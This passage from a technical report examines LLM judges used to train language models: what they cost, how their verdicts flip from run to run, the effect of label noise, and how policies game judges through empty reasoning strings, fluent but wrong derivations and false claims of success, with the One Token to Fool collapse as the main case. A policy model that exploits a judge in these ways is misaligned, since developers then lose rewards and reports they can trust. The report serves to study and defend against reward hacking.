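Scoring n answers individually takes n judgments, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. Eight answers need 8 scores or 28 comparisons, and 16 answers need 16 scores or 120 comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the comparisons to 56 and 240, respectively.

When Liu and colleagues used a judge that compared answers in pairs and rewarded each answer by its share of wins, training on the same hardware took roughly six times as long as with a judge that scored each answer separately. That is about what we would expect if the judge is the bottleneck. Scoring 8 answers takes 8 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28 (3.5 times as many), or 56 (seven times as many) if each pair is judged in both orders. The longer training time kept them from running larger experiments of this kind.

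Developers can avoid the quadratic growth by comparing each answer with one fixed baseline, which takes eight comparisons for eight answers. Liu and colleagues did this to track progress, with GPT-4o's answers as the baseline. But once the policy beats the baseline nearly every time, the verdicts no longer separate its better answers from its worse ones.

### Smaller judges

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is one way to reduce the compute needed. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score about 164,000 answers, then trained Qwen3 models on its reasoning and scores. Based on the times they report, this imitation stage took about 160 to 240 GPU-hours, and a further stage of reinforcement learning took 640 to 1,280. The total is well below the 3,840 GPU-hours needed to serve the resulting judge for one training run, and the same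 judge can be used for many runs.

Judges that score without reasoning are cheaper to train and run, and they can do well on a fixed test. Fine-tuning on the scores alone raised a 14-billion-parameter model's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 87.8, close to that of the best reasoning judge. But every policy trained against a judge of this kind ended up gaming it.

Decision models are even cheaper. They read a question with a fixed set of possible answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text. TypeSafe's Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, so it could judge the 100,000 pairs in both orders for about $10. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and a similar model from Perplexity with three inexpensive LLM judges. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate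 in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

Decision models do worse when they have to work out whether an answer is correct. Subramanian found that Jev chose the right answer on 82.3% of JudgeBench pairs, against 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Giving Jev a reference answer, which GPT-5.6 wrote once per prompt, raised its accuracy to 91.4%. The same reference can be used for every answer to a prompt, so picking the best of 16 cost half a cent per prompt, about a sixteenth of what GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost, with almost the same accuracy. The test used questions with a single correct answer, so the saving may not carry over to essays or advice. Jev was also easier to mislead than GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Adding a note to the evaluator to the wrong answer reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts, compared with 1% of GPT-5.6's.

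### Sending only uncertain cases to a strong judge

Developers can also use a cheap judge for most pairs and pay for a strong one only where the cheap one is likely to be wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers directly. For each pair it gives a predicted difference in quality, p, and an uncertainty, u. They set a threshold and apply a simple rule:

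- if u is at or below the threshold, use p;
- if u is above it, ask DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and use its verdict instead.

The uncertainty, u, measures how unfamiliar a pair is to the reward model. It is the square root of 1 + λv, where λ is a constant and v grows as the pair's internal representation moves away from the reward model's training data. A familiar pair therefore has a u near 1, even if its two answers are almost equally good. Xu and colleagues chose this measure because a strong judge can help with unfamiliar pairs, but probably can't help much when the two answers are that close in quality.

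They compared the rule with sending the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random. These are the results on RM-Bench, a test in which style often points to the wrong answer:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, most uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
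| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, so the share of pairs sent to it understates the running time. Sending 44.1% of pairs took 53% of the time needed to send them all. At that point, the rule's lead over random choice is 4.8 points for the same number of calls, but about 3.4 points for the same running time.

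The gains in training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, its win rate rose from 24.5% to 28.1% with the reward model alone, and to 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a similar share chosen at random, the win rate was 28.5%. They didn't train a model with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it isn't clear how much of the gain from doing that the rule captured.

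The saving depends heavily on the task. Subramanian let decision models judge first, then sent the pairs they were least confident about to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, sending Opus 17% of pairs matched the accuracy of using Opus alone. On JudgeBench, sending it 60% still left accuracy about two points below Opus alone.

Routing also can't fix errors that both judges make. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's confident errors, compared with about half if the judges' mistakes had been independent. Even with the best possible thresholds, combining a decision model with an LLM judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Routing is therefore mainly a way to save money, unless the second judge is much better than the first, as DeepSeek-R1 was.

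### Costs outside the unit price

Developers pay for some labels that they can't use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports paying crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers still had to pay the workers they dropped as unreliable, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost more per 100 examples, at $68.75, but less per 100 usable examples.

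Larger purchases have the same problem. Lambert says a typical small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still refining the instructions. A team also needs its training and evaluation systems ready before the first delivery, or it can't tell the vendor what to change. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

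Labels from a judge need checking too, and the checking can cost more than the labels. Suppose a developer asks experts to review 2% of the 100,000 pairs. At $10 each, those 2,000 reviews cost $20,000, twice the largest judge bill in the table above. From them, the developer could estimate the judge's rate of agreement with the experts to within about two percentage points, but could easily miss a rare bias, such as a tendency to prefer one kind of false claim.

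If a developer finds a fault in the labels only after training, buying new ones costs less than the rest of the repair. The developer also has to correct the judge or its instructions, retrain any reward model that learned from the bad labels, and then train the policy again. For a run like Liu and colleagues', retraining the policy would take another 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge.

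## Why the same judge gives different labels for the same answers

An LLM judge that labels the same pair of answers twice can pick a different winner the second time. The flip rate measures how often this happens. The verdict can change because the software samples words at random, servers round numbers differently from run to run, or a reasoning judge generates different reasoning. It can also change because someone has changed the prompt, the order of the answers or the model.

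Researchers define the flip rate in two ways. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, uses the chance that two runs disagree. If a judge picks answer A in nine of ten runs, Yagubyan's flip rate is 10% and Ayyagari's is 20%, because 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree.

### Random sampling

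The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are, so a judge that gives answer A a probability of 0.77 names answer B in about 23% of runs. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same judge should always name A.

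Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers, deliberately close in quality, 50 times each at temperature 1. The average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of pairs caused most of the flips. At temperature 0, over ten runs per pair, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. Order bias may also have contributed, since the temperature-0 runs apparently shuffled the order of the answers between runs, as the main experiment did.

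A judge's repeated scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was smaller, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. So if a judge scores each answer once and gives them 8 and 7, the difference is weak evidence that the first answer is better.

### Rounding and batching at temperature zero

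Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision, so they round as they add, and the total can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the other 0.4. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports getting 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in random orders.

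People often blame the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU), which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. But a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is batching:

1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
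2. To run fast, the GPU software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. The numbers are then added in a different order, so the rounding differs and the probabilities of the next token shift slightly.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one comes out on top.
5. The model continues from the token it has picked, so the rest of the text can differ as well.

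To measure this effect, the lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

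Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Higher numerical precision helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability varied when the serving conditions changed. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, the standard deviation was about 0.0033 with the common BF16 number format and 0.0007 with FP16, which keeps more digits.

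A small shift in the judge's probabilities can reverse a verdict held at 0.501, but not one held at 0.90. For this reason, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) argues that a changed vote may only mean that the two answers are similar in quality.

### How much verdicts change in practice

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on saved answers from ten models. All four ran on Google's cloud platform, and their flip rates still differed about 40-fold:

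| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Mean score on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 8.33 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Verdicts are also less repeatable on harder material. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested at temperature 0, average repeat reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench.

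Overall results are much steadier than single verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had 11 judges compare 2,303 pairs of answers for safety, then repeated the comparisons at temperature 0. Between 0% and 5.7% of votes changed, but no model's win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. In Ayyagari's experiment, no candidate switched between beating and losing to the baseline in any rerun, although Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in at least half of the comparisons between runs. Raising the temperature also changes individual scores more than averages. In Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, a judge's average scores ranked levels of sycophancy equally well at three temperatures, while the variance of its individual scores grew about tenfold.

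A steady leaderboard is therefore no guarantee of steady training data, because each preference label usually comes from one verdict on one pair.

### Different reasoning, different verdict

A reasoning judge may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and wherever two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a different pick can change the reasoning that follows. On the ice question, one run might begin by checking the density of ice and another by listing the strengths of the longer answer. The two runs could then reach opposite verdicts even though the prompt and the model are the same.

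Once a judge has argued for a winner, the probability of its final token reveals little about how difficult the case was. To identify difficult cases, a developer has to run the judge several times and compare the verdicts, which multiplies the cost.

It isn't clear how much of the measured flip rate comes from reasoning. Ayyagari's judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. Ayyagari names these explanations as one possible source of flips but did not test the judges without them. But Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that more reasoning slightly improved judges' consistency.

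### Prompts, order and model versions

Small changes in the wording of a judge's prompt can change its labels. Yagubyan wrote two judge prompts with the same meaning and ran each 20 times on ten pairs with both judges. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of pair and judge. The sample is small, and some of those majorities were probably narrow, but the result suggests that developers should test a judge together with its prompt.

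Swapping the order of the answers has a larger effect. Feng and colleagues showed judges 1,120 pairs in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them and Llama 3 8B on 76%. If random sampling were the main cause, their measure of order inconsistency should have changed with temperature, but it barely did. Inconsistency roughly tripled when the answers all came from one model, as they do in GRPO, and so were closer in quality.

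A new version of a judge can also change the labels. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Sonnet 4.6 also gave lower scores on MT-Bench, averaging 7.64 against 8.33 for the same answers. GRPO would cancel a uniform drop because it subtracts the group's mean, but a filter that keeps only answers scoring at least 8 would discard more answers. Developers can't always keep using the same version. Ayyagari had planned to test an older Gemini Pro model, but it became unavailable on the platform during the study.

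Newer versions of a judge aren't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four datasets and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next.

A developer normally keeps the same prompt and model version for a whole training run, so any error the prompt or version causes affects every label in the same direction, unlike errors from sampling and rounding.

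### The arithmetic of label noise

Suppose that without noise a judge would prefer A with probability p, and that each label is then reversed with probability e, independently of everything else. The judge records a win for A if it preferred A and the label was not reversed, or if it preferred B and the label was reversed:

P(label says A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.13, the observed probability is about 0.80. The noise pulls every preference towards one half, but as long as e is below 0.5, it doesn't change which answer wins more often. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.4. A reward model trained on enough of these labels would still rank the answers correctly, but with too little confidence.

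Noise also means that developers need more labels. If noise flips each label with probability e, it multiplies the better answer's lead by 1 − 2e, and detecting a small lead takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. At e = 0.13, that is about 1.8 times as many.

If developers know e, they can correct the DPO loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the label as recorded − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

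Averaged over the random label reversals, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. When the probability of a reversal, e, is 0.13, the corrected loss is 1.18 times the ordinary loss minus 0.18 times the loss for the opposite label. At e = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the correction's denominator, 1 − 2e, is zero.

### Why voting helps less than expected

A simple remedy is to ask the judge three times and take the majority. If errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of the votes are wrong:

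P(majority wrong) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

With e = 0.13, this is about 4.6%. Five votes would bring it down to 1.8%, and eleven to about 0.1%.

Yagubyan's judges fell well short of this. The majority of three votes disagreed with the majority of all 50 about 10% of the time, and the majority of eleven still disagreed about 5% of the time. The formula assumes that every pair has the same error rate, but judges flip mostly on near-ties. In an extreme case, a judge might always be right on 74 pairs out of 100 and choose at random on the other 26. Its average error rate would be 13%, and taking the majority of three votes, or even 101, would not lower it. These errors do limited harm when the two answers really are equally good, but a hard label doesn't show whether the choice was random or clear.

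Errors can also be correlated, which means that votes on the same pair tend to be right or wrong together. Yang, Hou and Yang sampled repeated votes from Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlations for MiniMax judges were 0.66 to 0.71. Under the statistical model they fitted to these votes, a judge with a 13% error rate and a correlation of 0.7 would still be wrong about 12.6% of the time after a majority vote of three. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

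Using several different judges helps somewhat, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent, probably because models share some mistakes. Agreement between models can therefore be misleading. In Mao (2026), *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, leading models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.17 for two careful human annotators.

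Even when voting works as the formula predicts, it may be a poor way to spend money on training data. Single votes on three different pairs carry about twice as much information as three votes on one pair, by the same square rule. Repeated votes make more sense for a small test set, where each verdict matters and new pairs are scarce.

### What noisy labels do to training

DPO gets gradually worse as random label noise increases. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reversed some of the labels in preference datasets. In one set of runs, the DPO-trained model beat its starting model 85.4% of the time with no added reversals, 80.4% with 20% of labels reversed and 69.8% with 40% reversed. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist noise, won 88.2%, 88.2% and 81.6% of the time at the same three levels.

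*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the answers of models trained on noisy labels with those of a model trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate would mean the noise had done no harm. Ordinary DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed and 34.5% with 30% reversed. The paper's method, which gives less weight to labels it estimates to be unreliable, stayed above 53% throughout. It also beat ordinary DPO when trained on clean labels, so some of its advantage probably doesn't come from removing noise.

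Reward models can also learn from noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues' models did so when a third of the labels favoured the lower-scoring answer. Most flip rates measured at temperature 0 are much lower than a third. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate of 4.9% means that about 2.5% to 5% of its labels differ from its usual verdict.

These experiments mostly reverse labels at random, but a judge's mistakes often depend on what the answer says. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a reversal depend on features of the example. DPO and a related method, SimPO, got worse quickly as reversals increased, and existing noise-resistant methods helped only moderately.

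### Random errors and exploitable errors

For training, the important question is whether an error survives averaging. We can write a judge's score for an answer as

score = quality + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a judge's score that changes from run to run and averages to zero. Bias is the judge's average score for an answer over many runs minus the answer's true quality.

A policy can't learn to exploit noise, because nothing it writes makes a lucky score more likely next time. Noise can push a single update in the wrong direction, but these pushes tend to cancel over many updates, while bias pushes the same way every time. Suppose a judge gives answers in a certain style 0.2 extra points, and its scores have the standard deviation of 0.6 that Yagubyan measured. Someone reading a few verdicts wouldn't notice the bonus, but it would be easy to detect by comparing 10,000 answers in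 that style with 10,000 equally good ones in another, because the judge's noise would add an uncertainty of less than 0.01 points to the average difference. A training run like Liu and colleagues' collects millions of scores, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring style more common.

A policy can exploit a judge's error even if the error appears in only some runs. A judge might reject a certain kind of empty answer four times out of five and accept it the fifth time. The judge would look erratic, but a policy that otherwise received no reward on hard questions would still gain by writing such answers.

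Making a judge deterministic removes noise from its labels but leaves the bias, so the judge becomes neither more accurate nor harder to exploit. The same is true of any repeatable reward, including one computed from embeddings. Determinism may even make the judge slightly easier to exploit, because a policy can find a bias in fewer attempts when the signal is less noisy. Deliberate variation can help more. Bai and colleagues drew one of their 16 principles at random for each comparison, which should turn errors tied to one principle into noise, though errors common to all 16 would remain.

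Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured both kinds of error in the same judge. When they reran GPT-4 Turbo on identical inputs, 5.7% of its votes changed, but the win rates moved by only half a point. When they added only an apology to the start of every answer from one model, that model's win rate rose by an average of 15 points. They also tried a panel of three judges, chosen partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. The panel was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies still affected its verdicts.

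## What counts as gaming a judge through reasoning

Reasoning-based gaming is a narrow kind of reward hacking in which a judge favors an answer more than it merits because the accompanying text looks like sound reasoning or is presented as such. A policy can also exploit a judge's bias without giving the judge any reason to believe the answer. For example, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant raised answers' win rates by adding apologies to them.

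Under this definition, the judge must have scored the answer higher than it would have without the text, and training must have made the policy write more such text because that text earned reward. The policy doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone or know that its answer is wrong.

### Three forms

In the simplest form, the policy's response looks like reasoning but contains none. For example, when asked why ice floats on water, the policy writes that it will work through the problem step by step, then ends its response without doing so.

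Another form of gaming is a fluent derivation with a wrong result, which policies can learn to write in training. The three paragraphs that blame air bubbles would be an example if they moved from premise to conclusion in plausible steps. Such derivations seem to work because judges often follow an argument instead of checking it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases where the judge accepted a wrong answer on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. In 89% to 100% of these cases, the judge checked the work against the answer's own rule without testing that rule on the puzzle.

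Judges also fill gaps in an argument. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, while the LLM judges passed it. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in chains of reasoning and found that the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, missed the change more often in steps full of procedural words such as "let" and "substitute" than in steps with fractions, roots and other concrete mathematics.

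The remaining form is a false claim about what the policy did or how good its answer is. For example, a policy answering a question about ice might say that it confirmed the air-bubble explanation in a physics textbook. It might also invent rules and claim that its answer satisfies them, or praise its own answer. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges of AI agents accept more failed tasks as successful when the agent claims success in its stated reasoning.

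### Length bias, persuasion and honest error

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes padding, flattery and formatting tricks as exploitation of surface features, and treats fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the judge separately. In practice, a long derivation could win because of its length or its argument, so we need a way to tell which.

One way to test whether an explanation's content sways a judge is to replace it with other explanations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone, but only 29.7% when an ordinary explanation supported the answer. Generic explanations with no details of the question made judges slightly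 more likely to reject, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much more likely to. The presence of an explanation therefore can't by itself account for the drop in rejections.

An explanation doesn't need to sound manipulative to mislead. When Cai and colleagues had a model rewrite its explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, the rejection rate for wrong answers was 29.9%, almost the same as with plain explanations.

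Persuasion is legitimate when the reasoning gives the judge evidence that helps it accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, explanations made judges accept more of both. The share of correct answers that judges wrongly rejected fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone looking only at accuracy could easily miss that judges had become more accepting.

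Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two effects. Let R be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, W the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve:

discriminability = z(R) − z(W)

criterion = ½ [z(R) + z(W)]

Discriminability measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and a lower criterion means that it accepts answers more readily. The average rates give a discriminability of about 0.54 and a criterion of about −0.46 without explanations, compared with about 0.61 and about −0.84 with plain explanations. With plain explanations, the judges accepted answers much more readily but were hardly any better at telling right from wrong.

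Some judges use reasoning as evidence. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges grade a small model's answers to 500 factual questions, of which only 23.2% were correct. We calculate from their results that when judges could also read the model's reasoning, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from about 50% to 86% for Qwen3-8B, but fell from about 45% to 23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from about 29% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected more of the correct answers, about 44% instead of 9%. Even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from a more capable model.

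These experiments show a weakness that a policy could learn to exploit, but they don't show gaming, because nobody had trained the models that wrote the explanations against the judges. An honest error is a wrong answer that the policy would have written even without such training, and a judge may well accept it. A developer can't tell gaming from an honest error by looking at a single accepted answer, and so has to compare many answers from before and after training. If approval has risen without any gain on the gold standard, and the answers now contain more of the text that wins approval, the policy is gaming the judge.

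### Hard cases

Suppose the policy correctly explains why ice floats, then adds three paragraphs of needless checking. If the reward is a yes or no for correctness, the answer deserves its yes and the padding doesn't change the reward. But if the judge scores out of ten and the checking raises the score from 7 to 9, the extra two points are undeserved, and GRPO will push the policy towards the padded version. To find out why the score rose, a developer could replace the checking with equally long filler. If the score stays at 9, the cause is length bias, and if it drops, the judge was rewarding the appearance of checking.

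A correct answer can also rest on bad reasoning. The policy might correctly say that ice is less dense than water, but explain that ice has lighter molecules, when the molecules are the same. Gupta and Joshi point out that the judge's acceptance is right if the reward is for correct final answers, but a false positive if it is for valid reasoning.

The hardest case is a wrong answer that the policy could not have identified as wrong, as would happen if every text in its training data attributed floating ice to air bubbles. We can start by showing the judge the answer without the explanation. If the judge still accepts it, the judge has the same misconception and the reasoning made no difference. If the judge accepts only the full version, the reasoning caused the approval. Cai and colleagues tested wrong answers that their judges rated "definitely incorrect" when shown alone. The judges accepted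 36% to 39% of these when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for a generic explanation.

A sincere mistake can also be persuasive, so this test alone is not enough. It counts as gaming if training has taught the policy to argue more convincingly without making it right more often, even if the policy could never have detected its mistake. Gaming in this sense does not imply dishonesty, which some readers may find odd. But a definition that required the policy to know it was wrong would be very hard to apply, because researchers would have to establish what the policy knew each time it gave a wrong answer.

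### The training run that collapsed

The clearest example of empty reasoning came from a failed experiment in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. Partway through training, the trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

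The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, its whole answer was the same two-word phrase introducing a thought process. Nearly all the other answers were similar statements that it would solve the problem. The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct, even though it had the reference answers and the policy's answers contained nothing to compare with them.

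Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was using ten strings that contain no solution. Six were openings of the kind the policy had learned, including one word in four languages, and four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. They submitted each string as the complete answer to every question in five benchmarks, about 18,000 questions in all. Every acceptance was therefore a false positive. Two of the benchmarks cover general subjects, and the other three are GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH and AIME (competition mathematics).

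The table shows each judge's average false positive rate, its highest rate for any single string on a single benchmark, and its agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues did not measure that agreement for o1 or Claude.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst rate | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
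| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge (fine-tuned to grade) | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier (fine-tuned to grade) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned to grade) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

A judge that accepts few empty answers on average can still accept many on a particular benchmark or for a particular string. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on one general benchmark but 28.2% on AIME. General-Verifier almost never accepted most of the strings, but it accepted one opening on 87% of AIME questions.

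A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to this weakness. Qwen2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.88 but still accepted two thirds of the empty answers. A developer who checked it only against human labels on ordinary test answers would have missed the problem, because those answers all attempt the question.

Some of these acceptances don't depend on the appearance of reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 72B accepted a blank space 89.0% of the time and the opening from the failed run 90.9% of the time. On AIME, the rates were 17.9% and 82.3%, so the opening had a large effect there. Under the first condition of the definition, only the difference between the two rates counts as approval due to apparent reasoning, and the remaining acceptances reflect a more basic failure to check the answer.

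Empty cues can also sway a judge that compares two answers. In *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) inserted short phrases between the two options to suggest reflection. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the worst cases on preference data, and typically by 2% to 9% on factual questions. This is weaker evidence about gaming because the wrong option always came second, so the judge may have favoured whatever followed the phrases. A policy also controls only its own answer, not the text between two answers.

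Newer judges resist the best-known strings but not every string. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. The models accepted the opening from the failed run on only 3.2% and 1.5% of problems, but one of them accepted a single symbol on 84.7%. This kind of flaw harms training only if the policy happens to write the string, so a judge's false positive rate alone cannot predict what a policy will learn.

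### Why larger judges did worse

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest false positive rate, but it was useless as a judge, with a kappa of 0.10. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

They offer a tentative explanation. The smallest model may only compare strings, and so reject anything that looks different from the reference answer. Slightly larger models recognise loose similarities in meaning but can't verify them. Mid-sized models make the requested comparison. The largest may solve the question themselves, find that their solution matches the reference answer, and reply yes without using the policy's answer.

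If that is right, hiding the question should help, because the judge would have nothing to solve. Hiding it cut Qwen2.5 72B's average false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on one of the general benchmarks, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't explain all the false positives. Hiding the question is also risky outside mathematics, where a judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

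### Step-by-step judging and voting

Zhao and colleagues also asked judges to reason step by step before the verdict, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. These are the average false positive rates for the two Qwen judges:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 72B, single verdict | Qwen2.5 72B, reasoning and voting | Qwen2.5 7B, single verdict | Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
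| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

The results varied by model and subject. For Llama 3 8B, the same changes cut the rate on AIME from 82% to about 8%. On the general benchmarks, the changes helped three of the four judges tested but made Qwen2.5 7B worse.

This error is largely systematic, so voting may not remove it and can even make it worse. If a judge accepts an empty answer in 60% of independent runs, a majority of five accepts it about 68% of the time. Voting helps only when the judge rejects the answer more than half the time. For example, an acceptance rate of 30% would fall to about 16%. A panel of different judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together amounted to only about two independent votes.

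The step-by-step instruction may itself have led the judges to accept some empty answers. Both Qwen judges accepted empty answers most often on easy arithmetic and least often on AIME, the hardest of the three mathematics benchmarks. We would expect this if reasoning led them to solve the problem and then approve their own solution. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and because they changed the prompt and the voting together, we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

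### Retraining the judge

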